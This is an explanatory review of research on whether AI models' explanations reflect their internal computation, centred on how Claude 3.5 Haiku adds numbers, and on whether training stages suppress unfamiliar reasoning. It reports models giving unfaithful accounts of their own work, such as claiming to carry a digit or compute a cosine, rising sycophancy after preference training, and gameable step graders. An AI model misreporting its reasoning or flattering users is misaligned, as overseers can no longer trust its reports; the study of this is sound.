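# Whether AI Models' Explanations Match How They Compute, and Whether Alignment Training Suppresses Correct but Unfamiliar Reasoning

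## The two questions and the terms they need

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can solve a problem by one method and describe another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model estimated the sum and worked out the last digit in parallel, but when asked how it got 95, it described carrying the 1.

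That gap raises two questions. Do the explanations that models give reflect the computation that produced their answers? And does the training that makes models safe, readable and agreeable to people remove correct methods that people would not use themselves? Evidence on one question does little to answer the other, because a method can survive training and go undescribed, as Haiku's way of adding apparently did, and training could also remove a method that the model used to describe accurately. The questions are easy to confuse because a model that never mentions a strange method looks much like a model that has lost it.

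### What happens between the question and the answer

A language model works on *tokens*, chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, which adjust them based on the surrounding text. One run of the network over the text so far is a *forward pass*, which produces the next token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again. The numbers the network computes during a forward pass are its *activations*.

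None of this has to resemble what a person does with the same text. For example, chatbots until recently miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which Barolo attributes to their receiving the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters.

A model can take intermediate steps within one forward pass that don't appear in its output. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues found activations that represented Texas during that computation. When they replaced these with the activations that represent California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

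Other steps do appear in text. A *chain of thought* is what a model writes before its answer, and the answer can depend on it because each forward pass takes in all the text so far. A *post hoc explanation*, such as Haiku's account of carrying the 1, comes after the answer and so cannot have helped to produce it. The literature often uses one name for both. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls them "self-explanations", while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes them.

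Saying that a model's answer can depend on its chain of thought is weaker than saying that it does. To test whether it does, experimenters stop a model, cut or alter its chain of thought, and let it finish from there. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian research institute, describes what Lanham and colleagues found when they did this in 2023. The edits greatly reduced accuracy on hard tests but barely changed it on easy ones, even when the experimenters deleted the whole chain. A model can therefore need this kind of text in one case and not in another, and good performance does not show which is true. In May 2026 a reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, but two months later Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still described the science of such "reasoning" as far from settled.

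### Four ways for an explanation to be good

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. People tend to judge explanations by plausibility, which is a poor guide to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason for it, may assume the program actually used that reason. The worst case may be a reason that is convincing but unfaithful.

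Under this definition, human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because raters would need to know already how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. Measuring how much an explanation helps users cannot establish its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would appear only with correct answers, but every highlight would misstate what the model had relied on.

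They also argued for asking how faithful an explanation is, and on which tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Because an explanation only approximates the process it describes, it loses information, and anyone who looks hard enough will find an input on which it fails.

*Completeness* is the extent to which an explanation mentions what influenced the answer. A true explanation is incomplete if it leaves out some of those influences. *Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow a text, usually a chain of thought. A text can be easy to follow without being faithful.

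Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because the credit history is short and because the applicant typed the form in capitals. The explanation "The income is too low for the repayments" is legible and plausible, but false. "The credit history is short" is faithful but incomplete, because it leaves out the capitals. An explanation that gives both reasons is faithful and complete, but many loan officers would not believe it. A printout of every activation that carried the two reasons would be complete, but nobody at the bank could read it.

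### The human precedent

Psychologists studied this problem in people long before it arose in machines. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them. The paper also describes an older experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. He helped those who were stuck by casually setting one cord swinging, and they typically thought of using a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, and those who had also seen a useless decoy hint credited the decoy. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people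 explain such choices using a general theory of what would cause them. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one, so even a correct report may not come from observing the process. They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they did not claim that people could never be accurate. Later work found more accurate introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between homes or films and then state how much each feature had counted. The stated weights tracked the weights that best fitted their choices, with average correlations between 0.57 and 0.86, and people described their own choices better than observers who had seen the same choices. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that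 the proper target of introspection is the deciding itself, whereas the stocking case concerns the causes of a decision.

### How developers train a model

Training comes in stages, and each uses a different signal. Developers first train a *base model* only to predict text, using trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Lindsey and colleagues ran Haiku without its chat formatting, so that it behaved like a base model, and gave it the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". It continued with pickleball, although it had no information about such a person. When run as an assistant, the same model replied that it could find no record of him.

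*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model further on chosen example responses, raising their probability until the model's own output resembles them. Verma (2026) sums this up as teaching form in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*.

*Preference training* pushes a model toward responses that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs less compute and learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Verma thinks this stage shapes a model's taste well but does little for correctness, because a model used as the judge can overrate flattering answers. *Safety training* has a narrower goal: it uses fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make a model refuse or avoid harmful responses.

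*Reinforcement learning on checked answers* (RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards") rewards a final answer that a program can verify and leaves the steps free. In the variant that Verma uses for nearly every run, the model makes several attempts at one problem, attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

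Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, so the two correct attempts become more probable and the two wrong ones less probable, whatever method each used. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Verma therefore calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source", because it reshapes attempts that the model already makes.

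These stages usually run in the order just given, with safety training somewhere alongside preference training. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an unusually open family of models, whose makers released the data for every stage. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that both the instruction-following and the reasoning versions went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checked answers. The order can vary. Verma notes that people who work on checkable tasks often skip preference training, and that DeepSeek-R1, the model that made this kind of reinforcement learning famous, went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice.

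*Alignment training* covers safety training, preference training and training for readability. It excludes reinforcement learning on checked answers, because the check doesn't depend on whether a person would like the solution.

### Where relatable behaviour comes from

Models sound like people because people wrote most of the text they learn from, including many of the example responses, and because human raters favour some answers over others. No training stage is designed specifically to make a model relatable, but developers can make models sound more like people by rewarding a chain of thought for being easy to read.

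Training on ratings raises the worry that a model will lose correct but unfamiliar methods. Suppose a geometry problem has two correct solutions, one using a familiar construction and the other a page of unusual algebra. A program that checks the answer gives both full marks, but a rater who prefers the familiar solution makes the model less likely to produce the other.

Such traits can also arise without human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports how often a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users after each stage of its training. The rate more than doubled after preference training, and the increase persisted through later reinforcement learning, even though nearly all the preference pairs came from a heuristic or another model's judgments.

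### Three meanings of "suppression"

*Unfamiliar reasoning* means reaching correct answers with a method or notation that people would not normally use. The claim that alignment training suppresses such reasoning has three possible meanings, and each needs its own evidence.

Training might delete the method. The model would then never use it again, no matter how many answers researchers sampled or how they worded the request, and brief retraining would not restore it. Deletion is hard to establish because a longer search might still find the method.

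Training might only make the method rarer. Researchers can check this by sampling many answers to the same problems before and after training and sorting the correct ones by method. A common shortcut is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that gets a problem right one time in fifty therefore scores 2% on a single attempt and about 87% on a hundred, so its single-attempt score can make it look as if it has lost an ability that it still has. But pass@k doesn't track which method produced a correct answer, so a model that has replaced an unfamiliar method with a familiar one may keep its score.

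Training might instead leave the method in use but stop the model from describing it. To show this, researchers have to find the method in the activations, interfere with it, and see the answer change while the text gives a different explanation or none. Haiku's arithmetic is a method that runs without a matching description, but only a comparison with an earlier version of the model could show whether alignment training caused the mismatch.

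Identifying deletion or rarity also requires an earlier version of the model for comparison. This makes models like Olmo 3, whose developers released the intermediate stages of training, better suited to this work.

### The opposed views

Some people think a model has no view of its own computation and bases its explanations on human examples, producing accounts that merely sound likely. Others think its explanations leave much out but do depend on what happened inside the model. There is a similar disagreement about whether alignment training makes models lose correct methods that people would not use. Some think it does, while others think the methods can still be recovered after training, though the model perhaps uses them less often or doesn't describe them.

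## How a model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

At school, people learn to add numbers such as 36 and 59 from right to left. Six and nine make 15, so they write 5 and carry the 1. Then 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9, which gives 95. They add the ones first because the tens digit depends on whether the ones produce a carry.

A model that answers only "95" has nowhere to write the carried 1, so it must produce the answer in one forward pass. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this by a method other than recalling a memorised answer or working through the school method internally.

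### A rough size and an exact last digit

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced what led to the answer. One path through the network worked with approximate sizes. Activations that represented a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to others that represented a sum near 92. Another path worked only with last digits: one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum ended in 5. Of all the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and the paths together settled on it. (There was also a path of intermediate precision.)

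This method, as traced, has no carry step. In the method taught at school, carrying the 1 gives 95 instead of 85. Haiku instead uses its estimate of the sum to choose among numbers ending in 5. The estimate can be a few units off and still lead to the right answer, because the nearest alternatives, 85 and 105, are each ten away from 95.

### How an attribution graph works

The evidence comes from an *attribution graph*, a diagram of what influenced one particular output. Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the model's artificial neurons and built the graph from that, because they found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Each layer of a model like Haiku has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each token. The substitute imitates the output of those blocks using 30 million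 *features*. Only about 235 of them are active on an average token, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.

The graph for a given prompt has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt and each of the most likely outputs. The number on an arrow between two features is how much the first raised or lowered the input of the second. The method takes the original model's attention patterns as fixed, so a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming arrows. Whatever the substitute fails to reproduce enters the graph as an "error node", which has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph, typically removing nine in ten nodes and reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

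Addition suits this method unusually well because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plot when each feature fired. A feature that tracks the size of the sum shows up as a diagonal band, and one that tracks last digits shows up as a grid. When the researchers looked only at examples of text, they made mistakes, such as taking a feature for "6 + 9" to be a general feature for sums ending in 5.

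That "6 + 9" feature works like one entry in a memorised addition table, and a short argument shows why the network needs such entries. A feature fires when a weighted total of its inputs is above a threshold, which can be set at zero. Write $f(x,y)$ for that total when the problem is $x+y$. Each number makes its own separate contribution to the total, so

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, making the left side positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. A feature therefore can't detect a particular sum directly from two separate digits in one step. The network needs an intermediate stage that responds to particular pairs of digits.

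### Testing the graph on the model itself

A graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of one group of features at a time in the original model and observed the effect on the other groups and on the answer.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path weakened while the size path stayed mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as though it had added the 9 to itself and kept the size of the original sum. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. Reversing the "6 + 9" features spread the answer over a range of about five numbers. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict the exact output. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it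 gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such explanations of exact outputs "with a grain of salt".

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "6 + 9" feature was also active outside arithmetic problems, in lists of academic references. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes count up from 1959, the model predicted the publication year 1995, the sum of 1959 and 36, whose last digits are 9 and 6. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 + 9" changed the prediction to 1998. The "6 + 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Neither text presents an addition problem, so the feature seems to be a general component that the model uses wherever addition helps predict the next token.

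The method misses a lot. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even there, the graphs capture only a fraction of the mechanism. Because the graphs treat attention as fixed, they can show that information moved from one token to another but not why, which is the interesting part for some prompts, such as multiple-choice questions. In a smaller 18-layer research model, the best substitute picked the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, before any correction for errors. And when Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of an intervention in the substitute and in the original, the differences grew with each layer. So the account of 36 + 59 is probably right about the main division of labour, but the network may well do other things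 with those two numbers too.

### Numbers as positions on circles

The last-digit path treats 6, 16 and 36 alike, so it works like a clock face with ten marks, where counting past 9 leads back to 0. Researchers who studied how models represent numbers, rather than how they reach a given answer, found such circles of more than one size in the activations. A number's position on each circle is its remainder after division by the circle's size.

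| Size of circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Positions added | Position of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5, which wraps round to 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 15, which wraps round to 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 |

Adding two numbers means turning through one angle and then the other. On the circle of 10, each mark is 36 degrees from the next, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. The full turn is the ten that a pupil would carry. The circle of 10 does not record it, and only the circle of 100 tracks the size of the sum.

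The circle of 100 alone could in principle represent every number below 100, but neighbouring numbers on it are less than four degrees apart, whereas on the circle of 2 they are on opposite sides. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an interpretability company's summary of its own research, suggests that the small circles are there to make up for the large one's imprecision, though it calls this "something of an open question".

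Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the same 10,000 sums right. They modelled the activations for a number $a$ as

$$\text{helix}(a)=C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\,\big]^{\top}.$$

The nine entries in brackets are the number itself, which increases linearly, and a pair of coordinates for each circle. The matrix $C$ maps these nine values into the space of the thousands of activations at that token. The representation is called a helix because a point that moves around a circle while also moving steadily in one direction traces a shape like a spring.

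They then proposed that the models add by what an earlier paper on small networks had called the "Clock" algorithm. In GPT-J, which they examined most closely, it has four steps:

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices, each at its own token.
2. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last token.
3. The neuron blocks of layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for $a+b$.
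4. The neuron blocks of layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into the answer.

To check that the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and overwrote the activations at that number with the fitted helix of the right one. The model's score for the right answer rose by up to 7.21. Copying in the complete activations raised it by 8.34, and using a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. The helix, which has nine numbers, therefore produced most of the effect of the complete activations, which have several thousand. The evidence is weakest for step 3. A network could use the identity $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$ to find the position of a sum by multiplying the coordinates of its parts, but they could not isolate that computation in the model. They also acknowledge that the Clock may be one method among several,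 and their evidence for it was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

### One module for sums, months and weekdays

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a study for Goodfire, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B adds two numbers. They traced much of the step that combines the numbers to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Switching off those 28 cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off every other neuron in the layer left it at 86%. Each of the 28 works on one size of circle, and the outputs of the neurons that share a circle add up to an arrow pointing at the sum's position on it. Two neurons handle the circle of 2. Switching off only those two moved some of the probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers, which have the opposite parity.

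Llama uses the same neurons to answer questions about the calendar. When asked "what month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to make 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this instead of counting around a circle of 12, even though earlier work had found that models represent the months in a ring. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying activations between prompts. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with February, and activations from the August question made it complete an unrelated sum with 14 (or, strangely, with 114). Some of Llama's wrong answers came from adding correctly and then failing to turn the total into a month. On month questions that it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activations still produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of trials.

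In their steering test, Feucht and colleagues changed the sum inside the model. They located the circles using only plain addition problems. Then, while the model was working on a question about months, weekdays or hours, they moved the model's position on every relevant circle to that of another number. If the sum for "four months after March" changes from 7 to 6, the answer should change from July to June. The answers did follow the sum across the tasks, which is strong evidence that the model uses the circles. However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size to get this effect, which they take as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. Goodfire calls its own account "compelling, but incomplete". The work covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it does not explain how 14 becomes February. It has also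 probably missed some neurons for the larger circles, since most of the accuracy lost with only the 28 neurons switched on was on sums of two large numbers.

### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found a less orderly process in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They examined individual neurons in four models, including two that Kantamneni and Tegmark also used (GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B). In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the total) were enough to get arithmetic right, and 91% of these matched some simple rule. One neuron in Llama 3 8B fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule determines the answer, but for 226 − 68, enough neurons raise the score of 158 to make it the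 highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation.

Switching off all the neurons that followed one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The drop was only partial because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen for each problem, brought accuracy close to zero. When a model got a problem wrong, the rules that applied gave the right answer slightly less support, though no fewer rules applied.

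These accounts mostly describe one mechanism at different levels. A neuron that fires for even numbers is a heuristic at the level of neurons, and at the level of representations it reads a position on the circle with period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the neurons that mattered in GPT-J fired periodically, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same rules as Nikankin and colleagues, but saw that the rules feed into one another in stages, so they proposed "graph of heuristics" as a better name than "bag of heuristics". They also regard Haiku's two paths as roughly the precise and imprecise versions of the Clock. The 28 neurons in Llama look like a bag of heuristics grouped by period.

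Some disagreement remains. Nikankin and colleagues consider the circles "only a partial view", and Ameisen and colleagues partly support this, since Haiku has features for sums that begin with 9 or 95, which circles cannot describe. It is also unclear whether the whole process should be called an algorithm, because a true Clock would be equally reliable on every pair of numbers in its range, and GPT-J gets a fifth of them wrong. The evidence may best fit a Clock combined with many helpful rules of thumb, at least for models of this size.

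### The carry that Claude described

None of these accounts includes a carried 1, though the researchers may have been looking for something else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for the carry directly in *MIB*, a set of standard tests for interpretability methods. Adding 17 + 25 needs a carry, and adding 30 + 47 does not. If a network stores the carry somewhere, copying the stored value from the second problem into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. Of the several methods they tried for locating the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, the best produced the predicted answer 65% of the time. In the same model, the same kind of search for the chosen answer to a multiple-choice science question succeeded up to 100% of the time. *Parasite Features* (2026) states the result more strongly, saying that Llama gets over 99% of these sums right, yet this family of methods cannot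 match its activations to a carry. The model may still hold one in a form that the methods don't detect.

One reason Llama might not use a carry is that it receives 36 as a single token, while the school method needs the 3 and the 6 separately. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with a separate token for each digit might work differently. Mueller and colleagues tested one such model, Gemma 2 2B, and found even less sign of a carry (44% at best), though that model is also much worse at adding.

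Haiku nevertheless said it used the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how it produced the 95 in that conversation and found the same kinds of features as before, so the conversational setting had not made Haiku switch to the school method.

The explanation is partly right, because Haiku does use something like the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But nothing in the graph corresponds to the carry, and the explanation leaves out the estimate that fixed the tens digit. An explanation can thus mix a fairly faithful step with an unfaithful one, and a reader who knows only the school method cannot tell which is which.

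Anthropic suggests that Haiku learned the two skills in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but text contains no instructions for adding inside a forward pass, so training had to produce a method that gave the right next token. This is plausible, and the next section discusses why answers and derivations teach different things, but it is still a hypothesis. The graph that Lindsey and colleagues describe for this conversation traces how Haiku produced the number 95, not the words "carried the 1", so it does not show how Haiku composed its explanation.

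### What the example says about alignment training

Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight production model and had the alignment training that a released assistant gets. It still added by a correct method that schools don't teach, though it described its addition the way a human would. So alignment training does not delete every unfamiliar method.

The lesson is limited because nobody has published the same graph for Haiku before its alignment training. The closest comparison is the 18-layer research model, which Anthropic trained only to predict text. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure there, though less clearly. Nikankin and colleagues tracked Pythia-6.9B, another model without alignment training, over the course of its training and found that its heuristics accumulated gradually from early on. Training on prediction alone seems to be enough to produce this way of adding.

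Addition is also an easy case for an unfamiliar method to survive alignment training, because a rater who sees only "95" can't tell how the model got it and so can't mark the method down for being odd. A strange method that the model writes out in full is much more exposed to being marked down.

### When the carrying account can be true

Haiku's explanation was post hoc. But if a model works through a long sum in writing, and writes "6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1" before it moves on to the tens, "I carried the 1" may accurately describe its chain of thought.

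*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the reasoning a model writes out affects its answer. Two versions of a model, one taken after supervised fine-tuning and one after full training, wrote out solutions to 100 sums of two-digit and four-digit numbers. Each version was then given its own reasoning or the other's, cut off after a third, after two thirds or just before the answer. The supplied reasoning clearly affected the output. Two attempts to find and manipulate the carry in the activations failed, although the paper cautions that this does not show the carry is absent. The model may therefore use the written text to carry digits while still computing each small step, such as 3 + 5 + 1, with lookup tables and circles. A model can also write down a step it did not perform, as Anthropic found when Claude claimed to have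 calculated a difficult cosine.

Models that produce the answer to a long sum digit by digit, without writing any working, fall between these cases. They need to account for carries to get the digits right, and there is some evidence that they represent carries internally. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) trained simple classifiers to read carries from a model's activations. It attributes digits that are too low by one to missed carries, and digits that are too high by one to carries added by mistake. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that models process the ones, tens and hundreds in largely separate circuits. When the experimenters changed the ones digit so that it should have produced a carry, the results suggested that some other mechanism handles carries. Reading a value from the activations does not prove that the model uses it, as *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) notes about its own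 layer-by-layer study of Llama 3 8B.

A network can learn to carry if its training requires it. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small model on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer, and found that the model encoded the incoming carry at those spaces. The paper argues that this is consistent with the results on large models, because their training data never forced them to carry systematically.

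## What models learn from final answers and from written derivations

In training, a base model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text, and its loss on the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log p(y_{t+1}\mid y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. It doesn't depend on how the network computed those probabilities.

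When a model is trained on the text "36 + 59 = 95", its loss on the answer depends only on the probability it gives to 95. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01. A network that estimates the size of the sum and looks up its last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, has the same loss as a network that carries a 1 if both give 95 the same probability. Other texts include the working, such as "6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1". The model then has to predict "carry" and "1" as well, and its loss is higher if it predicts that the text will go straight to 95. Training on many such texts teaches a model to write these steps in this order.

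Worked solutions that describe carrying do not push a model to add by carrying. A step such as "6 + 9 = 15" is one more bare sum, and any internal method that gives 15 will do. When an explanation comes after the answer, a model can even predict the words about carrying without adding anything, just from how such explanations usually go. One network can therefore learn a way to add and, separately, a way to write about adding, and the loss does not depend on whether the two match. When the derivation comes before the answer, however, later forward passes can read it. The steps then make the answer easier to predict, so training favours a model that uses them.

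### Published solutions leave out the search

Written derivations also differ from the thinking that produced them. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference is small for easy problems and large for hard ones. A textbook solution to a school algebra exercise shows roughly how anyone would solve it. Their example of a hard problem is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point of a finite set until it hits another point, which becomes the new pivot, and this repeats forever. Contestants had to show that some starting line uses every point as a pivot infinitely often. The proof takes a few sentences and no advanced knowledge, and it starts by choosing a line that splits the points roughly in half. Only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools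 that failed, and the reason for choosing the halving line is unclear until one knows how the proof ends.

Xiang and colleagues write the real process as

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1,\dots,s_n,a),$$

where $q$ is the question, the $s_i$ are the published steps, $a$ is the answer and the $z_i$ are the thoughts that nobody published. The windmill proof is all over the internet, but the failed attempts are not. A model that learns from the proof alone has to learn to write "choose a line that halves the points" directly after the question.

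*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn more from text when some of the thoughts its writers left out are put back. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, insert background knowledge and reasoning between the passages of mathematical web pages, and then continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the result. It solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 5.7% after training on the raw pages and 19.4% after training on step-by-step paraphrases of them. Most of the gain therefore came from spelling out the steps, and the inserted thoughts added another six points. GPT-4o-mini could see the passage that each thought had to lead up to, so it was constructing reasoning towards a known result, not recovering the writers' own thoughts.

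### Grading answers and grading steps

After this first stage, developers can choose what to grade. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task. The study used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For outcome supervision, the model repeatedly wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and trained on those that reached the right number. For process supervision, it trained on solutions that people had written out.

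They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of solutions with a *right* answer in which human raters found at least one wrong step. At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model (a second model that scores solutions) chose among them.

| What the model trained on | How it chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
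|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training gave nearly the same accuracy, but models trained on final answers reached right answers through wrong steps much more often. The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if it counted only errors that both raters marked, and rise to 31.7% if it counted errors that either rater marked.

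One of the bad solutions is to a problem that asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly multiplied 3 by 2, wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubled the 6 to get 12. The 6 is right and may well have helped the model reach 12, but the sentence is nonsense, and rewarding the final answer does nothing to correct it.

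Uesato and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that reward models trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right agreed with human labels of the steps more often (85%) than with their own training labels (77%). Recognising a sound step is probably easier for such a model than working out the answer. When the researchers trained the solver against this reward model's scores instead of the final answers alone, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warned that this might hold only in subjects like mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers, and that a written trace need not show the model's internal reasoning. A low trace error therefore means that the steps are correct, but not necessarily that the model used them.

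In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems and far more feedback, including 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They trained only reward models, not the model that wrote the solutions, and tested how often each reward model could pick a solution with the right answer from many samples. The reward model trained on step labels succeeded on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent exams it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the two had learned from different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also trained small reward models on identical ones, using the large reward model in place of the human labellers. Training on step labels again gave better results. All of these scores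 count final answers, so they show that grading the steps helps to find right answers, but give little evidence of how sound the steps in the chosen solutions were.

Under the labelling rules, labellers marked a step as negative if it was incorrect or "unreasonable", but they could mark an odd but valid step as neutral. Uesato and colleagues noted that process supervision selects for steps that people understand, whereas outcome supervision may favour strategies that people find hard to follow, if those are the easiest way to score well. Process supervision therefore discourages strange methods that work as well as bogus steps, both of which outcome supervision can allow. Neither paper tested whether valid but strange steps were suppressed.

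### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The field has mostly chosen to reward final answers, especially since DeepSeek-R1. Human step labels are expensive, so some methods use models to score the steps instead. According to *VeriGate* (2026), these models give plenty of information about individual steps but can be biased or gamed, whereas a program that checks the answer is reliable but gives no information about the steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that step rewards can lead to needlessly long chains of reasoning.

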